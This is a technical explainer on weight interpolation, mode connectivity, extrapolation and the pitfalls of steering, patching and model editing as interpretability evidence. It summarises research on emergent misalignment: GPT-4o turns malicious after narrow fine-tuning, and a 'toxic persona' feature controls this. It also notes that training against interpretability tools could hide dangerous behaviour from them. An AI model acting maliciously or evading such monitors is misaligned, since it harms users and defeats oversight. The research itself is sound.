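Scaling a task vector by a number between 0 and 1 gives a model on the straight line between the pretrained weights and the fine-tuned ones. Weight interpolation does the same for any two models with the same architecture, whether or not one started from the other:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B

The interpolated model is model A at λ = 0 and model B at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5, each weight is the average of the corresponding weights in A and B. Interpolation produces a single model, which takes no more compute to run than either original.

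### Measuring the barrier

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define the loss barrier as the largest value along the line of

L(θ(λ)) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)]

The bracket is the loss that the two ends would lead one to expect at that point. Two models are linearly mode connected if they have similar losses and a barrier close to zero. ("Mode" here means a trained solution with low loss.)

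| λ | Loss | Expected from the ends | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

The barrier in this example is 0.6. For a language model, this means the perplexity is e^0.6, or about 1.8, times the expected level. Some papers instead subtract the average of the two end losses, which gives 0.7 here, or the higher of the two, which gives 0.5. The definitions agree when the end losses are equal.

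A second-order approximation cannot produce a barrier between two exact minima. The loss has zero slope at both ends of the line, and a quadratic curve with zero slope at two points is flat everywhere. Any barrier therefore comes from terms of third order or higher, which the Hessian at either end doesn't measure.

### Flat loss with changing outputs

Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so averaging two models' logits never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. If the logits changed linearly along the line, there could be no barrier. So if there is a barrier, the logits must change nonlinearly, though they can also do so when the loss is flat.

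Suppose two models answer the same two questions, and each question has one right and one wrong answer. The table gives the logit of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so a negative number means a mistake.

| Model | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 0.68 |
| B | −1 | 3 | 0.68 |
| Average of their logits | 1 | 1 | 0.31 |
| A midpoint with unchanged loss | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.68 |

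Models A and B have equal losses but make different mistakes. If the logits changed linearly along the line between them, the model at the midpoint would answer both questions correctly, and its loss would be less than half of theirs. An exactly flat loss between A and B would therefore be evidence that the logits do not change linearly.

Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, put the neurons of image classifiers in matching order, then compared mixing two models' weights with mixing their logits. The separate models averaged 95.0% accuracy. Mixing logits raised this to 95.8%, while mixing weights raised it only to 95.2%. Near either model, mixing weights also changed the logits in a substantially different direction from mixing the logits directly.

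Even when outputs do change linearly, the two models may compute them in different ways. Suppose a classifier's output is w₁ × shape + w₂ × colour, where round and red count as 1 and square and blue as −1. If every test image is either round and red or square and blue, a model that uses only shape and a model that uses only colour give the same answers, and so does every mixture of the two. The loss is constant along the line between the models, but the output for a round blue object goes from 1 to −1. Constant loss is therefore weak evidence on its own that two models share a mechanism.

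### Distance and shared history

If the loss never curves more sharply than K and the two models are a distance D apart, the excess loss at the midpoint is at most KD²/8. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses this bound to explain why models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are easier to average. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a short way, and halving the distance cuts the bound to a quarter.

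In 2018, two groups of researchers found that curved paths of low loss connect independently trained networks, even though the straight line between them often crosses a high barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues formalised the straight-line case in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They found that models which share the early part of their training and then separate can have a straight path of low loss between them, according to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026).

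Curved paths work between more pairs of models than straight lines do, but a model partway along a curved path has to be trained, whereas one on a straight line can be computed by averaging the weights of the two original models. Yao and colleagues built curved paths between independently trained image generators, and between models that match images with captions, by moving a few layers at a time and retraining after each move.

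Starting from the same pretrained model keeps fine-tuned models close together and also helps their neurons correspond. Song and Zheng point out that pretraining gives each neuron a role, which it tends to keep during fine-tuning, so averaging two fine-tuned models combines neurons with similar roles. Independently trained models have no such correspondence.

### Neurons in a different order

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons shows the problem. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network then multiplies each result by an output weight and adds the products.

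| Network | Input weights | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | x without its sign |
| Copy with neurons swapped | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | x without its sign |
| Average of the two | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The original and the copy compute the same function, but a network with the average of their weights outputs zero for every input. The output at λ is |1 − 2λ| times the correct value, so it has halved by λ = 0.25. Swapping the copy's neurons back makes the two sets of weights identical, so interpolating between them no longer changes the output.

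A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. The total for a network is the product of the numbers for its layers. Neuron matching searches for an order that lines up one model's neurons with the other's before interpolation. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights, and activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa used this approach in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) to remove the barrier between independently trained image classifiers. According to Kiss and colleagues, it worked only for networks 16 to 32 times as wide as usual, though later work extended it to other kinds of normalisation.

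### Matching transformers

Transformers have further symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave the model's function intact. Reordering attention heads is one, just as reordering MLP neurons is. Another is multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and making a compensating change to its key matrix, so that the attention scores stay the same. A third is rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Rotation works because normalisation depends on a vector's length, which rotation preserves, once neighbouring matrices have absorbed the normalisation's learned settings.

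Theus and colleagues used several of these symmetries together. Their learned matching method starts from weight matching, then adjusts the transformations by gradient descent to reduce the loss of models near the midpoint. The table gives the barriers between independently trained models on two image datasets and a collection of books.

| Matching method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2, books |
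|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier for GPT-2 was 1.58 when the residual stream could only be reordered, not rotated, so differences in neuron order account for only part of the mismatch between transformers.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended learned matching to much larger models by transforming both endpoint models instead of one. They measured the barriers on ImageNet photographs for the vision transformer and on Wikipedia text for the language models.

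| Pair of models | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Two 1.8B models trained on different text | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Weight matching alone didn't help at these sizes. In Pythia-1B, for example, it left a barrier of 4.75. Learned matching still left a large barrier in OLMo-7B, with a perplexity of 52 at the midpoint compared with about 11 at each end. Size is evidently not the deciding factor, since Pythia-6.9B is almost as large as OLMo-7B.

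Low barriers after learned matching may exaggerate how well connected the models originally were. Li and Shen trained the transformations on Wikipedia text and tested the models on other text from the same collection. In Pythia-6.9B, perplexity was about 13 at both ends of the line but 9.7 a tenth of the way along it. The transformations cannot change what the models at the ends compute, so they must have adapted the models in between to this kind of text.

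Performance on other tasks supports this reading, because the interpolated model does much worse on them despite a barrier of 0.23 on Wikipedia. The original Pythia-1B answered 83.9% of a set of science questions correctly, while the interpolated model scored 64.4% with matching and 35.5% without it. On a second set of science questions, matching raised the interpolated model's score from 29.1% to 37.2%, still far below the original model's 56.7%. Li and Shen think that training the transformations on more text might preserve more ability.

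### Optimisers and bent paths

The barrier can also depend on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Two popular optimisers, AdamW and Muon, tend towards different solutions. With weight decay, AdamW limits the largest single weight, while Muon limits a matrix's largest singular value.

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) constructs a dataset and a network with two hidden neurons for which this difference creates a barrier. Solutions from the same optimiser are connected by a path of zero loss once their neurons are in the same order. But every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, even a curved one, reaches a loss of at least ½ at some point.

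The effect was much weaker in their experiments with small GPT-2 models. After learned matching, the straight-line barriers between models trained with the same optimiser were 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon across five datasets. On four of the datasets, the barriers for the two optimisers differed by at most 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the straight line with two segments that meet at a trained midpoint, which reduced every barrier to 0.06 or less. A path of this kind also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model, with losses between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they report. These results show no sign of an unavoidable barrier like the one in the two-neuron network. The straight-line barriers reached 0.45, but a slight detour avoids most of that rise in loss.

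### A small peak near each end

Accuracy can rise before it falls along the straight line between two matched models. Kiss and colleagues call this a Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak, or BUMP. They trained 100 image classifiers, each 16 times the standard width, matched them in pairs, and moved each model a tenth of the way towards its partner. Accuracy on new images rose by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without matching, accuracy fell by 0.07 points, and a move of the same length in a random direction had no effect.

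The gain was larger in weaker models. When the researchers deleted 95% of the weights, average accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the peak gain grew to about 1.5 points.

The shifted model does not simply copy its partner's answers. In each pair, it correctly classified about 60 images that it had previously got wrong. Its answer matched the partner's first choice on 40.7 of those, compared with 39.3 for an unrelated third model. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner instead supplies an informed direction that sharpens the model's existing decisions.

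Averaging out random error could explain these results. If each model's weights are a shared solution plus independent error, mixing 90% of one with 10% of the other keeps 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the error's variance, whereas moving in a random direction only adds error. Accuracy would then improve until the growing barrier outweighed the benefit. Whatever the cause, the barrier's height depends only on the worst point on the line, so it cannot reveal a peak in accuracy.

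### From quick answers to long reasoning

Developers often release one version of a language model that answers directly and another that reasons at length first. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) interpolated between the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and tested the mixtures on five sets of mathematics problems. The table gives output length relative to the Thinking model's.

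| Weight on the Thinking model | Accuracy | Answers with explicit thinking | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 0% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 0% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 64% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 100% | 73% |
| 1 | 88.2% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy rises fairly smoothly and peaks before the end of the line, but explicit thinking switches on between 0.3 and 0.7. Yang and colleagues emphasise the smooth trade-off between accuracy and length. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), which also merged direct and thinking Qwen3 models, describes a "phase change" in reasoning ability. Both can be right because they concern different measures of behaviour.

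At the halfway point, the mixture also produced explicit reasoning more often on easier problems. It did so on 83% of school mathematics problems but on only about half of those from AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

A second pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, behaved less predictably. On the 2024 AIME problems, the halfway model wrote 86% as much text as the reasoning model but solved only 20.0% of the problems, the same as the direct model. The reasoning model solved 43.3%.

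Yang and colleagues attribute the smooth behaviour of the Qwen3 mixtures to linear mode connectivity, citing a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two models' weights in every layer. But cosine similarity measures only direction, and two models with a common ancestor will score highly if fine-tuning changed them only a little. The mixtures' accuracy is better evidence that interpolating between the two models works.

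### Going past an endpoint

Extrapolation sets λ above 1 or below 0, which continues the line beyond one of the models. Low loss between the two models does not guarantee low loss beyond them. For example, if the excess loss is λ²(1 − λ)², it peaks at about 0.06 between the models but reaches 0.56 at λ = 1.5 and 4 at λ = 2.

Extrapolation can still help if training stopped before reaching the best point in that direction. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) extended the lines from base models through seven fine-tuned versions. Going further first raised and then lowered the scores that fine-tuning had improved. Fine-tuning had made Gemma-2-2B worse at programming and mathematics, and going further only increased the damage.

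Behaviour can change while the score stays steady outside the endpoints as well as between them. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used two checkpoints from reinforcement learning on programming problems. From λ = −0.5 to λ = 1.5, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat, but fewer programs exceeded their time or memory limits and more gave wrong answers. Further out, the models' output collapsed, and the usable range was narrower for the 7-billion-parameter model.

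Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, extrapolated to predict where training was heading. They studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and found that most weights moved in nearly straight lines over time. For over 70% of the weights, a straight-line fit explained more than 70% of the variation.

That claim describes the path of the weights, and the network's output can still change nonlinearly along it. When a task vector changes several layers at once, a layer's weights and input can both change. If the weights have changed by tΔW after training time t and the input by tΔx, the layer's output includes the cross term t²ΔWΔx. Wang and colleagues measured this term and found it negligible in the layer they examined. But its ratio to the linear term grows in proportion to t, so extrapolating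 three times as far triples that ratio.

In one experiment, the weights were projected forward from the checkpoints at steps 0 and 300 without further training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems peaked at a projected step of about 900, where λ = 3, and then declined. λ = 3 isn't necessarily a safe limit elsewhere, because λ is measured in multiples of the distance between the two chosen checkpoints. The usable range in the programming experiment ended near λ = 1.5 but could have covered a longer distance in weight space.

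Wang and colleagues blame the decline on errors in the estimated direction, which grow in proportion to λ. Curvature would also produce a rise followed by a fall, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Extrapolating the logits instead of the weights avoids any curvature between weights and logits, but requires running both checkpoints. This method improved the average score on four benchmarks from 44.8% with ordinary training to 46.7%.

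Returning to real training at regular intervals also limits the error. When 20 steps of training alternated with 100 steps of extrapolation, the model passed 38% on the AIME problems after 180 training steps, compared with about 1,100 for ordinary training. Each new extrapolation follows a freshly measured direction, as in the multi-step correction to attribution patching.

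## What these failures mean for claims about how networks work

A steering vector or an edit can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. But researchers also use interventions as evidence about what a network represents, where it stores a fact and how separate its abilities are. These conclusions need extra premises, some of which assume that the effects of interventions are proportional or additive.

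### From a steering effect to a representation

Suppose that adding a vector v of length 1 makes a model's answers hostile, and a researcher concludes that the model represents hostility along v. The inference has four premises:

1. Adding αv makes the answers hostile.
2. The smaller differences along v that ordinary inputs produce have the same effect, in proportion to their size.
3. When the model is hostile without steering, its activations have moved along v.
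4. No very different direction works as well.

The steering experiment establishes only the first premise. The second depends on linearity, which can fail at large steering strengths. Suppose a neuron in a later layer outputs max(0, v·h − 5), and v·h stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary text, so the neuron always outputs zero there. Steering that adds 10 to v·h raises the output to between 4 and 6, an effect that v never has on ordinary text.

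Premises 3 and 4 need separate evidence, whatever the strength of the intervention. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered four models towards ten simple topics, such as yoga and coffee, using directions from several interpretability methods. The directions from the logit lens and from sparse autoencoders were nearly at right angles to each other, yet both could make the models mention the topic. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that autoencoder directions mostly reflect text the model has already read, while logit-lens directions reflect the token it is about to write. Linear probes detected every topic with 100% accuracy, but steering with them required much larger interventions than steering with the logit lens.

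Evidence from unsteered activations can support premise 3. After fine-tuning on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, GPT-4o gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steered with 1,000 autoencoder features that had become more active after such fine-tuning, and kept the ten with the most control over malicious answers. Adding one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. The feature therefore varies with the behaviour in unsteered models and can also cause it. But since ten features could control the behaviour, premise 4 is doubtful for any one of them.

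If only the first premise holds, it still follows that a push of the tested size along v is enough to produce the behaviour on the tested prompts. This conclusion does not assume linearity, and it may be all someone needs to control the model.

### Effects through unused pathways

Activation patching avoids arbitrary strengths because every value it inserts comes from a real run. Subspace patching is a finer version that replaces only the component along a chosen direction v of length 1:

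a → a + (v·a′ − v·a)v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that the result can still be unlike any activation the model computes. Their simplest example is a network that returns its input x unchanged. Its three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is zero for every input, so only the third passes x to the output.

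The table shows a patch from input 3 into input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 1, patched | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The patch changes the output as if this direction carried the input, although the third neuron still has its old value. The effect comes through the second neuron, which the network never normally uses. Because the network is linear, half the patch would have half the effect, so a perfectly proportional response is no evidence that a model uses a direction.

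Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2 small when the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it changes the answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

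| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The layer's output matrix ignores one part of the MLP direction. That part has no effect by itself, but it differs between the two prompts, and the patch transfers this difference to a part that is normally inactive. In the residual stream, the learned direction hardly depended on the part that the relevant attention heads ignore, and further tests supported the view that the model really uses this direction.

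Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones. They argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, whatever the MLP does.

Another reading is that the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely but cannot rule it out. A reply to their work argues that such effects can reveal real causal structure, so the word "illusion" remains in dispute.

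### Training objectives that inflate effects

In the residual stream, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can exceed the whole. Let δ be the difference between the two activations and g the gradient of the output. To first order, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

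(g·d)(d·δ)

For a complete set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to g·δ, the effect of replacing the whole activation. The effect of one direction can exceed that total only if the effects of the others sum to a negative number.

For example, let δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). Replacing the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction halfway between δ and g has an effect of 1.21, and patching at right angles to it has an effect of −0.21. Patching along the halfway direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole activation because it also moves the activation along the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs. If g is (0, 1) instead, replacing the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5.

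If θ is the angle between δ and g, the best direction exceeds the whole activation by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last activation before the output, in tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, the factor is 3.3.

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows. At the last activation, replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed this effect. DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times that of changing the input, depending on the model. When they trained from the same starting directions to match the effect of changing the input, the result was typically within 3% of it.

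In six smaller models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-activation patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites (combinations of layer and position). At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant effect although replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with one other position. Most of DAS's effects at those 4,300 sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Holding attention weights fixed removed 58% of DAS's total excess over whole-activation patching across all sites, so much of that excess came from changes in where the model attends.

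These failures affect rankings of methods as well as claims about single directions. In the CausalGym benchmark, the published DAS score is typically two to three times the score for replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that this lead shows how far the DAS objective can push the output, and is not evidence that DAS locates the concept better.

Ordinary steering vectors are less exposed to this problem because they are average differences between activations, which are not trained to have a large effect. Patching along such differences produced 88% of the whole-activation effect in total. But patching moves an activation only as far as the two inputs differ, whereas steering can use any strength α. A large α could therefore exaggerate a direction's effect even if the direction was not trained.

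### From a successful edit to a stored fact

An edit to layer 6 that makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris shows that layer 6 stored the tower's location only if the edit worked by overwriting what was there.

Suppose three layers add 0, 4 and 1 to the logit margin of "Seattle" over "Paris", for a total of 5. An edit that lowers the margin by 7 reverses the answer whichever layer it is made in, even the first, which contributed nothing. Reversing the answer by editing a layer therefore doesn't show that the layer contributed to the original answer, even when the effects add perfectly, as they do here.

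A stronger version of this claim is that the size of an edit's effect measures how much the layer contributed before the edit. It depends on linearity because it assumes that later layers respond to the new output in proportion to how they responded to the old one. Large edits can break that assumption by outweighing the rest of the network, as happens when edits accumulate.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best where a fact appears to be stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J predicted correctly and located each with causal tracing, which adds noise and then restores activations. Meng and colleagues had used the same method to choose layers for ROME. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at nine layers.

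At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful when tracing located more of the fact there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's success varies too little across most layers for tracing to explain much. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved on average over 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these wider tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in editing success. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

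They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They think causal tracing is for a different question, where information is during a normal run, and they don't reject it. Tracing did correctly point to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Makelov and colleagues later proposed an explanation for why edits succeed in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's weight change closely resembled an intervention along one direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore work through a pathway that the model did not use for the fact. The edit still serves its purpose of changing the model, but this undermines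 the inference that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

A successful edit still shows that the layer's output at that token can determine the answer. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the relation between tracing and editing may differ for other kinds of knowledge or larger models.

### From unchanged scores to a specific intervention

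A specific intervention changes its target and nothing else. Researchers usually infer that an intervention is specific when the target score changes and the other scores do not. In doing so, they assume that the tests cover whatever might have changed, that the tests can detect a change that matters, and that the result also holds at the strength at which people will use the intervention.

If the test used a weaker intervention, the last assumption relies on damage growing linearly with the intervention's strength. If damage instead grows with the square of the strength, as it does near a minimum of the loss, a drop of 0.5 points at strength 1 becomes a drop of 4.5 points at strength 3, rather than 1.5.

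Small tests can also miss real damage. If a model answers 80% of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two independent tests of that size has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so a 10-point loss could go unnoticed. Using the same questions before and after the intervention usually narrows the margin.

A test can miss changes in a model's behaviour even on the prompts it includes. For example, Hase and colleagues' neighbourhood score measures how much an edit changes the probability of the new answer for similar subjects. If an edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then also places the Louvre in London, the score can still be perfect because the probability of "Rome" for the Louvre has not changed.

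Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of interpretability methods shows how much a method's apparent success depends on the strength of the intervention. The models continued 210 open-ended prompts for 30 tokens each. An intervention counted as successful if the intended topic appeared in the text, and Llama-3.1-8B scored the text's coherence. Its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.71 to 0.94.

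As the interventions grew stronger, success rose and then levelled off. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time with coherence within one point of the unsteered average. The tuned lens, which adds a trained linear step, reached about 60%. Other interpretability methods generally offered a worse trade-off between success and coherence, and asking the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of them. Text can also stay readable while its content goes wrong. For example, a model steered towards yoga said the coolest wildlife it had ever seen was a yoga class in a tree.

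A null result supports only the claim that any change was too small for the tests to detect on the tasks and at the intervention strength used.

### The case for almost linear features

In the essay *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Beren optimistically suggests that linear methods work because networks represent concepts as directions. If so, people could amplify, remove or mix those concepts, and perhaps build detectors for deception. Beren calls the idea speculative but sees a surprising amount of circumstantial evidence for it. Linear probes find many concepts, moving through the internal space of image generators smoothly changes features such as hair length, and ROME, task vectors and model merging all work to some degree.

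Beren suggests that training might favour linearity because linear representations are simple, generalise well and are easier for gradient descent to find, and because common activation functions are nearly linear themselves. A reader added that when a network has many overlapping features, each one needs to have a similar effect regardless of which others are active, and curved representations would make this harder.

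Another reader objected that anyone could test the claim by checking whether doubling a network's input doubles its output. Beren replied that this mapping is clearly nonlinear, but that the claim is about features. On this view, a nonlinear encoder turns the input into a vector of features z, and a nonlinear decoder turns z into the output. Adding and scaling features in z should combine their meanings correspondingly. Beren guessed that feature representations are about 90% linear, but described this estimate as completely uncalibrated.

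Many of the failures in earlier sections are compatible with this view, because a steering vector can be the right direction in z even if the decoder's response levels off or breaks down when the vector is applied at high strength.

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest, though. Averaging nearby checkpoints or adding small weight changes should work to some extent in any smooth network, because every smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. ROME relies on one matrix being exactly linear, and it can work even where a fact isn't stored. Linear probes and smooth changes over long distances in an image generator are better evidence, because smoothness alone doesn't explain them.

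Replies to the essay also cite work in which nonlinear methods recovered information about a concept after researchers had tried to erase it. Beren says the argument would fail if people find linear features only because their tools and intuitions can't detect any other kind. Training a model against such tools might push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools miss.

### Directions that drift during training

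Even if a concept or skill has a direction at one point in training, that direction may change as training continues. To study this, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, trained a small transformer on four digit-string tasks, such as sorting and reversing. They then trained it on one task until it lost another, and returned to the full mixture for up to 100 steps to reteach the lost task.

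As the model relearned the lost task, the few directions in weight space that best captured the task's gradients at each point changed. Their overlap with the original directions fell from 1 to between 0.12 and 0.17 in 100 steps, though it stayed well above chance. When training was confined to the directions measured at the start of relearning, the model got 10% of answers exactly right, compared with 30% for unrestricted training.

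Curvature can cause this drift. For a quadratic loss with Hessian H and learning rate η, the gradient after t steps of gradient descent is

gₜ = (I − ηH)ᵗ g₀

Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, η is 0.1, and the gradient starts at (1, 1). After 30 steps the gradient is about (0.04, 0.74), so it points almost entirely along the flatter direction. The direction stays fixed only if the starting gradient is an eigenvector of H.

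In LoRA adapters for two small GPT-2 models, the first ten steps of relearning spanned a space that contained 77% of the eventual weight change. The task directions measured before relearning contained only about 15%. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko conclude that useful linear structure exists but shifts as training proceeds.

In the small transformer, the tasks' gradient directions also overlapped little, averaging 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet training on one task lowered accuracy on the worst-affected other task by 56 to 95 percentage points. Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that an intervention will affect only the task it targets.

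These results concern gradients in weight space, so they don't directly contradict Beren's claim about features. Studies of concept directions in activations give mixed results. *Capsule Lens* (2026) found that the directions of individual concepts turned by only about 11 to 15 degrees at one layer over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the directions separating reasoning from factual recall stayed stable in early layers but shifted in middle and late ones.

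A description of a network's activations at one point in pretraining may not hold at another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared checkpoints of Pythia-70M at steps 3,000 and 143,000. A description of one layer's activations explained 91% of their variance at its own checkpoint, but at the other checkpoint it did worse than predicting the average. Rotating the activations before applying the description raised the explained variance to 73%, which means that much of the structure had survived in a different orientation.

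Directions can also change from layer to layer within one model. Across 29 models and 17 concepts, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.285 between a concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the concept forms. The exact figure depends on how the method chooses those layers. A claim about a direction should therefore specify the layer and checkpoint, and anyone who trains the model further needs to retest the direction.

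### Controls for a sound claim

Each control below removes one alternative explanation for an intervention's effect.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Many strengths, in both directions | The effect appears only at extreme strengths | An unused pathway that responds in proportion |
| Random directions of equal length | Any push of this size would do the same | The benefit of choosing the best of many directions |
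| A limit on incoherent text | The score changed because the text broke down | Fluent answers that are wrong |
| Unrelated tasks | The intervention damaged general ability | Damage to untested abilities |
| Replacing the whole activation | The training objective inflated the effect | An unused pathway whose effect is no larger than the whole activation's |

A sweep is most informative if it tests each push in both directions. Suppose a behaviour scores 50 without an intervention, 58 with a push and 46 with the opposite push. Half the difference between the last two scores, 6, is the part of the effect that changes sign with the push. Their average, 52, is 2 points above the starting score, and those 2 points come from curvature. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko used this method on random weight changes in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The linear part dominated when the typical change per weight was around 0.0001,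 and curvature dominated above that. On one set of science questions, curvature dominated at every scale, so even small changes could not safely be treated as linear.

Random directions need to go through the same selection process as the direction being tested. If the effects of random directions follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so comparing the best of 1,000 features with a single random direction would be unfair. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's accuracy on new yes-or-no questions by about 10 points just by selecting the best of many random weight changes and combining them.

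A random direction of equal length may not be a strict enough control either. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it may barely change the features the model uses. The difference between average activations on two unrelated sets of texts, scaled to the same length, is a stronger control.

Wang and colleagues steered each feature at the highest strength that kept incoherent responses at or below 10%. This compares features at a similar level of damage, which a shared strength would not do. A 10% limit still allows far more incoherent text than most products could tolerate, so the results are better evidence that a feature causes a behaviour than that steering has no side effects. Reporting results at several limits would show how much the conclusion depends on the limit chosen.

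Unrelated tasks should include some close to the target and some distant from it, since an edit can leave general knowledge intact while changing facts about similar subjects. The number of questions should depend on the smallest loss that would matter. For a model that answers 80% correctly, detecting a loss of 1 percentage point with two independent tests takes more than 12,000 questions in each test.

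Comparing the effect of patching a learned direction with that of patching the whole activation takes only a few extra runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the ratio of the two effects and repeating the test with attention weights held fixed. The comparison would not reveal the illusion in the three-neuron network, where both patches give an output of 3. Removing the part of the direction that has no effect on the output would reveal it, because the output then stays at 1.
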